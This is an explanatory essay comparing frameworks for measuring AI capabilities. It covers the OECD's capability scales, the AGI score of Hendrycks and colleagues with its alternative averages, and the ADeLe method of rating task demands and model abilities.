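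At level 4, the system identifies the problem without being told. It follows what happens on the ward, notices that the newest nurses keep getting the worst shifts, recognises this as a problem and develops a solution. It also builds rapport with people and improves with experience.

At level 5 the problem spans several fields and interacts with other problems. The unfair rota also involves bullying, employment law and patient safety, and the system has to deal with all of them while maintaining long-term relationships with the staff. The OECD calls this level "aspirational".

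A higher level does not necessarily require harder reasoning. Scheduling 5,000 nurses might be too hard for any human planner and still be a level 1 problem, while noticing that a colleague is unhappy may rate higher even though most people do it without effort. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues report in the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) that AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. That result alone would not raise the rating, because the problems, though extremely difficult, are fully specified in mathematical terms.

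### Why o1 did not raise the rating

The level 2 rating in problem solving is based on symbolic AI, meaning programs that work with explicit rules and symbols instead of patterns learned from data. The OECD names three kinds: planners, which search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal; satisfiability solvers, which look for a way to meet a set of logical constraints; and model checkers, which test whether a design can ever enter a forbidden state. The OECD describes such programs as superhuman in well-defined domains like logistics planning. A planner that outperformed every human expert would be a narrow system at level 5 on DeepMind's grid, but it is at level 2 on the OECD's scale because a person must first translate the problem into a form the planner can process.

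Even level 2 seems too high for planners, since the description of level 1 already includes logical constraints, planning and scheduling, which cover most of what they do. Model checkers fit level 2 better, because they trace the states that a design can pass through, and level 2 involves reasoning about states and transitions.

LLMs have almost the opposite strengths. They accept problems in everyday language, which is a level 3 skill, but the OECD's experts found them brittle and put them "more at level 1" for the kinds of problems they could handle. In late 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, an early "reasoning" model that works through intermediate steps before answering. The experts considered whether o1 met level 3 and concluded that hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, still made such models too brittle. The domain's rating therefore stayed at the level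 of the symbolic programs.

This decision was a matter of judgement, since the OECD's overview reports what its experts "felt" about o1 and gives no score that would have been enough for level 3. An assessor who relied on the comparison with standardised tests could have decided differently. *From PISA to AI*, a June 2025 OECD blog post by the project team, says that ChatGPT can outperform most students on tests like PISA, the OECD's international test for 15-year-olds. The experts had good reason to be cautious, because a model can pass an exam and still fail when someone rewords the questions. But without a stated test of brittleness, another panel could not check their decision or repeat it for the next model.

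### "Most aspects" or "all aspects"

The OECD has published two versions of the rule for awarding a level. In the overview, a system must have "most aspects" of the capability at that level. In the chapter on method, the OECD says that AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" up to that level, but that any specific system may lack some of them because the ratings reflect the general state of the art. The two versions could be consistent if the aspects missing from one system were present in others.

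The language rating does not fit this reading. The OECD put LLMs at the threshold between levels 2 and 3, and awarded level 3 even though they hallucinated, did not learn dynamically and could not reason analytically in a well-formed way. Other kinds of language system ranked lower, so they are unlikely to have filled these gaps. Under the "all aspects" rule, language would have been at level 2. The "most aspects" rule is imprecise, as is DeepMind's "most cognitive tasks", because nobody has said how many count as most.

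Differences between the overview's short description and the full scale add to the uncertainty. Level 3 in language includes "advanced logical and social reasoning ability" in the short description, but only "some forms of problem solving, logic and social reasoning" in the full scale. The full scale also requires no dynamic learning at level 3, only fine-tuning and similar processing after the main training, which LLMs undergo. An assessor using the full scale could place GPT-4o comfortably in level 3, while one who applied the "all aspects" rule to the short description would put it in level 2.

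### One flaw at several levels

The scales are also inconsistent about the level at which AI stops hallucinating. On the knowledge scale, systems overcome the problem at level 5. The language scale also puts critical thinking at level 5, but on the metacognition scale, systems can critically evaluate their own knowledge from level 3. Hallucination kept LLMs from a level 3 rating in problem solving but not in language, although level 3 in language requires a system to generate correct meanings reliably.

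The OECD acknowledges the mismatch, attributes it to differing views of how hard the problem will be to fix, and accepts that a future version may need to harmonise the levels. It also argues that the scales are useful for reminding the public that hallucination is only one of several obstacles to human-level AI. That is a fair defence of the scales as a means of communication, but it does not help anyone who wants to use a level as a condition for action. If a hospital decided to buy only diagnostic assistants at level 3 or above, its protection against invented facts would depend on which scale it used.

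### Why every rating is 2 or 3

The OECD describes the narrow range of ratings as an indirect consequence of how it built the scales. It put the steps that AI had already achieved at the lower levels and the remaining steps at the upper levels, so the state of the art was almost bound to fall in between. A committee using the same method in 2010 would probably also have rated that year's systems 2 or 3.

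The first set of ratings is therefore weak evidence of how far AI has come. The OECD team's conclusion in its blog post that AI is "still well behind humans across all scales" has to rest on the descriptions of levels 4 and 5 and on evidence that no system reliably met them, not on the numbers alone. Equal ratings also don't mean that two domains are equally close to human performance. Vision and creativity were both rated level 3, but the distance from there to level 5 depends on how each scale's team defined the levels.

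Later ratings could be much more informative, because if the level descriptions stay the same, a domain's move from 2 to 4 would show that AI has improved in that domain.

### Which people count as human level

Full human equivalence also means matching different people on different scales. In vision, level 5 means seeing as well as humans do. In manipulation, it means working as well as a skilled person under strict time limits. In creativity, matching the general population is enough only for level 4, and level 5 requires work as good as that of world-class creators, such as an internationally bestselling autobiography. Some level 5 descriptions exceed any human's abilities. In language, a system can learn any language on the fly from small datasets, and in social interaction it has unlimited social memory.

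The example tasks vary just as widely. For level 5 in knowledge, the OECD lists scientific research and public policy decisions. For level 5 in metacognition, its example is an assistant finding a computer file with a name like "eclipse" and emailing it to someone called Jason. Few readers would guess that this task is at the same level as scientific research, though it may well require good judgement about when a file is similar enough or when to give up.

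The levels on the creativity scale may not be in order of difficulty for people. A level 3 example is an installation that combines visual art, music and interactive elements to tell a complex story. A level 4 example is a journal entry that thoughtfully recounts the day, which far more people could produce. LLMs can write such an entry too, yet the OECD called them typical level 2 systems. This may be because level 4 concerns how the work is produced, including a search that refines the result step by step. Morris and colleagues avoid this complication by judging only what a system can do, not how it does it.

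The OECD lists the mixture of average and expert baselines among the limitations of the beta version. It plans either to make the baselines consistent or to vary them on purpose where a contrast would be meaningful. The choice affects its suggestion that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence, since no human would meet that benchmark as the scales stand.

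### Plans and delays

The OECD published the scales with a timetable for improving them. It planned to update the ratings for the first time at the beginning of 2026, covering newer reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. Starting in 2026, a standing panel of experts, modeled on a University of Chicago panel of economists, would answer monthly questions about AI's capabilities. A workshop that year would identify levels that lack good tests, and work on new tests would begin in 2027. Meanwhile, researchers can submit benchmarks to an online repository, and the OECD and its experts decide which are suitable for future ratings.

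The update did not arrive on time. In February 2026 Hobbs and colleagues still used the late-2024 ratings as the starting point for their scenarios, although their analysis drew on information up to October 2025. That same month, a forum post on the European Commission's site was drawing comments. In the post, *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, the OECD team still called the indicators a beta version and said that keeping them up to date was a priority for 2026. By June 2026 the OECD's project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, presented a new measure of how close AI comes to meeting the requirements of different occupations, but it announced no new ratings, expert panel or tests. No new ratings appear to have followed by early December 2026.

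The old ratings were already due for review when Hobbs and colleagues used them. They cite a benchmark of precisely specified digital tasks from 44 occupations, on which expert graders judged the leading system's output to be as good as or better than human work 47.6% of the time. The result is relevant to level 3 in problem solving, because the instructions for such tasks are in ordinary language. It is not enough to determine the rating, since a system can match people on average and still lack the consistency that the OECD requires.

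The OECD will also have to separate progress in AI from changes to its own scales. If it rewrites the level descriptions and rates new systems at the same time, either change could explain a move from level 2 to level 3. It could find out which by rerating GPT-4o and the other 2024 systems under the new descriptions.

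## An AGI score built on a theory of human intelligence

The OECD reports nine separate ratings, and DeepMind's 2026 framework would report ten percentiles. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead adds up its results to get one percentage, the AGI score. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and a system that meets this definition scores 100%. The paper has more than 30 authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus and the CHC theorist McGrew.

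The definition covers only cognitive abilities. It excludes motor skills and touch, although one point depends on how fast a system can move a mouse pointer. It also excludes specialised professional knowledge, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the score does not directly predict which jobs AI will automate.

### From ten domains to a hundred points

The ten domains come from CHC's broad abilities, some of which are merged. General knowledge, for instance, combines two of them. Each domain is worth ten points, which Hendrycks and colleagues divide among narrower abilities, most of them also from CHC.

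| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Top marks in US pre-university exams in two sciences | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve competition geometry problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
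| Long-term memory storage | Reproduce a limerick two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Choose the flat pattern that folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech in a noisy room | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a flash of colour | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

In on-the-spot reasoning, two points are for deduction, which a system can earn by matching the human score of 86% on a set of logic questions. Two more are for theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or believes. One point is for planning, and one is for adaptation, measured by the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The system sorts cards by an unstated rule, learns only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes. It earns the point by making fewer than 15 errors.

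The remaining four points are for Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles that require completing a pattern of shapes. The system attempts the puzzles once as pictures and once as descriptions in words. On each version, it earns one point if it reaches the 50th percentile of people, or two if it reaches the 90th. This part of the score is norm-referenced, but other parts are criterion-referenced. For example, a system earns four points for retrieval if it invents answers to fewer than 5% of a set of factual questions, regardless of how often people would.

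Hendrycks and colleagues define the battery by its tasks rather than by a fixed data set. Passing a named benchmark is often necessary but not sufficient, and graders should reword questions to catch models that have trained on the answers. Anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time, so the definition should outlast any one benchmark. Two graders may reach different totals, a drawback that Hendrycks and colleagues accept. Outsiders also can't repeat the Raven's tests exactly, because the two sets of puzzles are private.

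### Where GPT-5 gained and lost points

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. Twelve of the 30 points GPT-5 gained depend on images or sound: six in auditory processing, four in visual processing and two in working memory. Much of the rise therefore came from new kinds of input and output, not only from better reasoning or knowledge.

Of the 43 points GPT-5 missed, ten were for long-term memory storage, the only domain in which both models scored zero. Graders must run these tests in a new session, typically after the system has had 48 hours' worth of other experiences. They might ask it to recount the plot of a 3,000-word story, name someone from a photograph of their face or encrypt a message with a cipher it learned earlier. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja, a co-author of the paper, and Hiscott, a journalist, attribute the zeros to current models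 being "frozen" after training and reset with every new session.

Some of these tests would be hard for people too. Many educated adults could retell the story two days later, but few could reproduce a short mathematical proof. Hendrycks and colleagues describe 100% as the score of a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the battery, not someone who merely has a college degree. They report no total for any actual person. Full marks on Raven's alone require the 90th percentile, so at most about one person in ten could score 100%, and they would also have to pass everything else. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* nevertheless treats 100% as the human level, as the definition suggests.

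### What is known about 2026 models

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an AGI score for a model released that year. In August, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score is therefore old, and models have improved since. The research group Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 150 on its open-ended index of capabilities and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162. Points on that index cannot be converted into points on the AGI score.

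GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, which Hendrycks and colleagues link to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments whose goals the system has to infer. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.96 out of 1 on a test of spatial working memory, up from 0.48 for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But adaptation is worth one point and visual working memory four, so these gains could add only a few points to an AGI score. Memory storage could add ten, but graders would have to agree on what counts as remembering.

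### Memory inside or outside the model

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for ways of using a strength to cover for a weakness. One is to use a long context window, the amount of material a model can consider at once, in place of long-term memory, as programmers do when they load an entire codebase into a session. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention and does not scale to tasks that take weeks. Another contortion is to have the system search a database or the web before answering. This covers for the model's inability to reliably recall what it learned in training and its lack of a lasting record of its own experience. The tests for storage and for invented facts therefore require graders to switch off external tools.

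AI products can already remember a good deal with the help of external memory systems. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that such systems score between 68% and 85% on LongMemEval, which asks about facts from earlier chat sessions. They take in the conversation history and retrieve the relevant parts when someone asks a question. Some of the storage tests require something close to this, such as recalling a phone number, but others require the system to apply a user's preferences without a reminder.

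It is unclear whether a product's built-in store of notes counts as an external tool. Hendrycks and colleagues give internet search as their example of a tool, and suggest that a real solution might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A store of notes falls between the two. A grader who excluded it might give even the strongest 2026 model zero for storage, which would limit its total to 90%.

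"A Definition of AGI" excludes tools on the grounds that people who mistake a workaround for a real ability will misjudge when AGI will arrive. That makes sense for diagnosing what a model lacks. DeepMind's approach of testing the whole product is better for choosing an assistant, since the user cares whether it remembers, regardless of where the memory is stored. The set-up can greatly affect a score. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning state between requests.

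### Three ways to average a profile

Since the ten domains have equal weight, the AGI score is the arithmetic mean of the domain percentages. A point counts the same wherever a system earns it, so strengths can make up for weaknesses. Two other averages limit this. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the three are:

arithmetic mean = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n

geometric mean = (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

harmonic mean = n / (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ)

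Equal proportional gains in any domain raise the geometric mean equally, so raising one domain from 10% to 20% helps as much as raising another from 50% to 100%. The harmonic mean works like the average speed of a journey in stages of equal length. One very low score pulls it down sharply, just as one very slow stage takes up most of the travel time and lowers the average speed. The table compares the means for some invented profiles.

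| Scores in ten domains | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% in all ten | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% in five, 30% in five | 60% | 52% | 45% |
| 100% in nine, 10% in one | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 100% in nine, 1% in one | 90% | 63% | 9% |
| 100% in nine, 0% in one | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The first two profiles have the same AGI score, but only the even profile keeps that score under the stricter means. The last row resembles an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, who concede that a form of amnesia would severely limit a system that scored 90% but had no memory storage.

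GPT-4 and GPT-5 each score zero on at least one ability, so their geometric and harmonic means are also zero and show no progress between the two models. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. It starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the original paper's figure, and gets a geometric mean of 16%. That result depends heavily on the number chosen, since replacing zeros with 1% would give about 39%.

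Fourati's own measure uses a formula that raises each score to a power p, takes the arithmetic mean, and then takes the p-th root. A p of 1 gives the arithmetic mean, a p of −1 gives the harmonic mean, and as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. The measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%.

Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, so the weakest ability limits the whole system. Khoja and Hiscott largely agree, writing that a system is arguably "only as strong as its weakest link", which is hard to reconcile with a score that adds abilities up. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. This is weak support, because a share of puzzles solved and an average over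 abilities are different quantities. When Fourati applies the measure to 17 benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro gets 67%, although it scored only 31% on ARC-AGI-2.

The stricter means also give too much weight to low scores. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0% to 30%, its AGI score would rise by three points, from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 54%. Fourati also applies the geometric mean within domains, which lowers GPT-5's auditory processing score from 60% to almost zero. That score is misleading, because GPT-5 matches people at transcribing speech, even though it earned no points for rhythm, musical judgement or handling the separate sounds in words. How much a weakness matters depends on the work. Managing a project requires remembering last week and translating a letter doesn't, so no single average suits both.

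### Equal weights and a human list

Hendrycks and colleagues give each domain 10% because they don't know which abilities matter most in AI. In people, reasoning tests predict performance on many other mental tests, which could justify a larger weight for reasoning. But they note that this correlation might not hold for AI.

Equal weighting is still a choice, because each ability's share of the score depends on how the domains are divided. Three of the ten domains are kinds of memory, so memory makes up 30% of the score. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov et al., 2026) lists long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability in CHC. Merging those two domains would leave nine equal domains and raise GPT-5's score to 61%. The paper's own model reduces the ten domains to two, acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems. *Taming the Centaur(s)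 with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC, but it uses five domains and gives sensorimotor ability half the total weight. A system with perfect scores in the four mental domains but no sensorimotor ability would therefore get 50%.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that their weighting is one of many possible, that the total could mislead, and that evaluators should publish the full profile with it. This largely answers the objection for anyone who sees the profile, since they can apply their own weights, but it doesn't help people who hear only the 57% total.

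The list of abilities also comes from people, through correlations among their test scores. Hendrycks and colleagues justify this by saying that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. That is a good enough reason to use the list as a checklist of what educated adults can do, but it does not show that a machine that passes the memory tests on the list would also pass others, as a person probably would.

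### A percentage or a set of levels

The best argument for a percentage is that it makes claims about AGI checkable. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society notes that neither specified a definition, test or threshold. With a published battery, a sceptic can ask for the score and see which abilities are missing. The result can depend on the definition, however. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed under a task-performance definition but failed under the CHC-based one.

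A shared number also makes forecasts comparable. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. However, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement among forecasters, and that much of it remains even among people with the same definition and information.

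A percentage also shows smaller changes than levels do. A system can improve greatly and remain an "Emerging AGI" on DeepMind's grid, because its overall level rises only when it reaches the next level on most tasks. But the AGI score also rises in steps, because systems earn whole points by passing thresholds. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, compared with 43.8% for the earlier GPT-4o. GPT-5 still earned no points for visual reasoning, which requires more than 80% on SPACE and on four other benchmarks. It also earned none for avoiding invented facts, because it gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions, and even a model that cut this rate to 6% would earn none.

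The points also differ in how hard they are to earn. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to close every gap except memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough. If they are right, the ten points for storage could take longer than the other 33 that GPT-5 missed. According to their article's subtitle, the framework suggests "we're already halfway to AGI", but this is true only of the points, not of the time or effort required.

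An OECD level comes with a description of what a system can do, whereas very different systems can get the same AGI score. GPT-5 would still score 57% if it lost all its mathematical ability and gained perfect memory storage. The total is more informative near the top of the scale. A model that scores more than 95% has missed at most four points, so it must have at least 60% in every domain. A model that scores 57% could have zero in as many as four domains.

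## Rating tasks and models on the same scale: the ADeLe method

A percentage score depends on the test as well as on the system. Adding hard questions to a benchmark lowers every model's score, although no model has changed. The ADeLe method (short for "annotated demand levels") avoids this by first rating how much of each ability a question demands, then finding the level of demand at which a model succeeds half the time. That level is on the same scale as the questions, so anyone can compare it with the demands of a task the model has never attempted.

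Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) first described the method in a preprint, and *Nature* published the final version, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, in April 2026. Burden and colleagues take the same approach in their proposal for the EU AI Act. So far, the method covers only tasks written as text.

### Rating what a question demands

The method uses 18 rubrics, one for each dimension of difficulty. Each rubric describes six levels of demand, with three sample questions per level. Level 0 means no demand, level 3 is "Intermediate" and the top level, 5+, is "Very high". In the five rubrics for knowledge, levels 1 to 5 roughly match elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. A language model, GPT-4o, reads one rubric and one question at a time, reasons step by step and rates the question's demand as a whole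 number from 0 to 5.

Eleven of the dimensions are general abilities, drawn from the same list of 14 that Burden and colleagues use and that other researchers had already used to study AI in the workplace. Zhou and colleagues dropped abilities that text cannot test, such as hearing, and split some of the others. They treat two abilities as distinct if many tasks could require a lot of one but not the other, even if scores on the two rise and fall together. CHC theory, by contrast, groups abilities by their correlations. That works for people, who change slowly as a population, but is less well suited to AI, because new models appear every few months. Two factor analyses of language models, done within months of each other, found three factors and one factor respectively.

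Five more dimensions cover fields of knowledge. The last two, atypicality and volume, make a question harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality matters because a model may have memorised a typical question from its training data. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need, so ten simple sums marked as one question have more volume than a single sum but need no better arithmetic. GPT-4o also gives each question a number for how hard it is to guess, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

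The table shows ratings for three questions: one about a population, one about a Baron Todd, and a medical one about a 58-year-old man.

| Dimension | Population | Baron Todd | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scanning | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Understanding language | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Expressing ideas | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning and abstraction | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Identifying relevant information | 2 | 2 | 2 |
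| Critical thinking | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Knowing what one knows | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Modelling other minds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Spatial and physical reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Applied sciences, such as medicine | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Everyday knowledge | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal sciences, such as mathematics | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Natural sciences | 0 | 0 | 4 |
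| Social sciences and humanities | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Atypicality | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Volume | 1 | 2 | 2 |

### From success rates to an ability level

A question counts towards a dimension only if no other dimension has a higher rating for that question. The patient question, for example, requires graduate-level medicine but only level 2 arithmetic. A model that gets it wrong most likely failed on the medicine, so counting the failure as evidence of weak arithmetic would be misleading. The question therefore counts only towards applied sciences. The population question likewise counts only towards identifying relevant information. Three dimensions tie for the highest rating on the Baron Todd question, at 3, so it counts towards all three.

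A stricter rule would use only questions that demand a single ability, but very few such questions exist. Testing every combination of demands is not feasible either, since six levels on 18 dimensions allow more than 100 trillion combinations.

The next step is to work out how often the model succeeds at each level. Here are some invented results for a model's knowledge of applied sciences, in which the patient question would be one of those at level 5:

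| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 92% | 80% | 60% | 35% | 17% |

The model's success rate falls below 50% between levels 3 and 4. A straight line between the rates at those two levels crosses 50% at 3.4, so the model's ability in applied sciences is 3.4. Zhou and colleagues instead fit a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve used in item response theory, to all the points and take the area under it as the ability, which is also 3.4 for these figures. With this score, the model still gets 40% of the level 3 questions wrong.

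This measure of ability is more stable than a percentage score. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B correctly answered 62% of the questions that counted towards natural sciences, and its ability was 4.3. If each of the 699 questions at level 5 appeared 500 times, its percentage would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and so its ability, would stay the same.

A model's ability level does not depend on how many hard questions a test contains, but it can depend on what else those questions require. If most level 4 science questions also require level 4 mathematics, a model that is weak in mathematics will appear weak in science. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that, under their rule, the curves depend on how demands are correlated in the set of questions.

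The 15 models tested ranged from the old Babbage-002, which answered 10% of all questions correctly, to OpenAI's o1, which answered 84%. A model's knowledge level depended mostly on its size. Reasoning models did better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. That last result is tentative because it is based on only about 300 questions.

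### The questions and the checks against people

The full set of questions, also called ADeLe, contains 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Most come from papers at AI conferences in 2024. Each item has 18 ratings, for a total of 289,944. Zhou and colleagues began with 21,996 items and removed those that seemed to have wrong, subjective or ambiguous answers and those on which two AI graders disagreed. When they checked 100 of the remaining grades by hand, 98 were correct.

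To test the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions on each dimension, 900 in all, with three people rating each question. They then settled large disagreements by discussion and small ones by majority vote. The measure of agreement is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when their ratings vary as much as random ones would, and researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. Zhou and colleagues report an average of 0.83 among the people before discussion, and 0.86 between the people's final ratings and GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's lowest figure was 0.75, for applied sciences. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the people almost as well (0.83).

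The rubrics are therefore clear enough for different raters to apply similarly. But the human raters were on the team that developed the method, so outsiders might agree less, and some questions were beyond the raters' expertise. Agreement also doesn't show that the levels match real difficulty, because people and GPT-4o could share a mistaken idea of what is hard.

The models' results provide a separate check on the ratings. If the ratings capture difficulty, models should succeed less often as demand rises. This held for 17 of the 18 dimensions, based on the questions that counted towards each one. The exception was spatial and physical reasoning, which few of the benchmarks test, so a model's level on that dimension means little at present.

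### What the benchmarks measured

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark measures what its designers claim. Zhou and colleagues require that its questions demand the claimed ability at varied levels (an average of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1) and demand little of anything else (an average below 2 on every other dimension). None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions.

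MedCalcBench, for example, is supposed to test medical calculation, but the only demand that varied enough was attention, the ability to find the right details in a long patient note. A civil service examination described as a test of logical reasoning varied mainly in the knowledge it required. OmniMath, a set of olympiad problems, did vary in logic and abstraction, as its designers intended, but it also varied in attention and in identifying relevant information.

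The thresholds of 2 and 1 are a matter of judgement, and a benchmark can fail the first condition and still be useful. A set of questions all at level 4 in logic would fail it because the demands don't vary, but the set would be a good test of whether a model can handle level 4. The second condition is more important, because when a benchmark mixes several demands, it's unclear why a model failed.

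Differences in demand can also explain results that seem contradictory. One small reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy version of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH. All four are supposed to test reasoning, so someone could use these scores to argue either that the model can reason or that it can't. The model's ability in quantitative reasoning was 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands level 2, while the hard OlymMATH questions demand about 4 and sometimes 5 on the reasoning dimensions. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy OlymMATH questions, but it also requires scientific knowledge, which the model lacked.

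### Predicting success on new questions

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict which questions a model will get right. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict success from a question's 18 ratings and its guessing number. They compared it with two predictors that use the question's wording: a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success, and a random forest that used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words.

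The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take at random one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave the first question the higher chance of success. A perfect predictor scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. Using a model's average score as the prediction for every question also gets 0.5, because it cannot tell any two questions apart. These are the averages that Zhou and colleagues report, with more weight for the more accurate models:

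| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings have the clearest advantage on new benchmarks, where predictions are most useful. The probabilities predicted from the ratings were also closer to the actual success rates, differing by about 4 percentage points on average on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama. Once the ratings exist, training the random forest takes about four seconds per model, while fine-tuning Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor. A company could use such predictions to send each question to the cheapest model likely to answer it correctly, or to a person if no model is likely to succeed.

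The advantage nearly disappears for o1, the strongest model. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for o1 was 0.71 with the demand ratings and 0.70 with the fine-tuned Llama. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions for strong models partly to a shortage of very hard questions. That shortage would matter more for the much stronger models of late 2026.

It is also unclear how much of the success comes from having 18 separate scales. Zhou and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5. Predictions based on this single rating scored about 0.70 on new benchmarks, slightly better than the fine-tuned Llama. A forest that used only the six most informative scales scored 0.74, almost the same as one that used the full set. But those six would be hard to choose in advance, because the most informative scales differ between model families. Logical reasoning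 ranked second for the Llama models but was not in the top ten for DeepSeek's.

None of these predictors uses the ability levels, and the forest learns directly from a model's past successes and failures. To test the levels, Zhou and colleagues subtracted each demand from the model's matching ability, converted the differences into probabilities and averaged them. The best version had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the forest on familiar tasks, and its probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points. A regulator or buyer might compare a model's profile with a task's demands by eye, which is informative but much less accurate than the main results suggest.

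### How many people could answer

The levels are also meant to reflect how many people could answer a question, with about a tenth as many succeeding at each level as at the one below. Two papers that share several authors differ by one level on the exact proportions. Burden and colleagues suggest that about one person in 10^l can solve a task at level l, which makes level 3 one in 1,000. Zhou and colleagues use one in 10^(l−1) as a rule of thumb, which makes level 3 one in 100.

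Zhou and colleagues also formally define a question's level as the highest l for which at least 95% of random samples of 10^l people would include someone who answers it correctly. But larger samples are more likely to include such a person, so Zhou and colleagues must mean the lowest l. The ranges in the last column follow from that reading.

| Level | Schooling, for knowledge | Rule of thumb | Share of people under the definition |
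|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elementary school | Everyone | 26% to 95% |
| 2 | Middle school | 1 in 10 | 3% to 26% |
| 3 | High school | 1 in 100 | 0.3% to 3% |
| 4 | Undergraduate | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 5 | Graduate | 1 in 10,000 | 0.003% to 0.03% |

From level 2 up, the rule of thumb fits the definition, but the rubrics don't always fit either. The level given to a typical high-school question implies that only one adult in 100 can answer it, which is hard to believe in a country where most people finish high school. The mismatch is even larger for the Sally-Anne test, an example from the paper. In the test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be level 4 in modelling other minds, which would mean that one person in 1,000 can solve it, but most children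 can do so by about the age of five.

The ADeLe paper takes the rule of thumb from statistics on education and extends it to all 18 scales, but leaves testing it on a sample of people to future work. The lower levels would be easy to check. Testing a few hundred adults would be enough to show whether roughly one in ten can answer a level 2 question.

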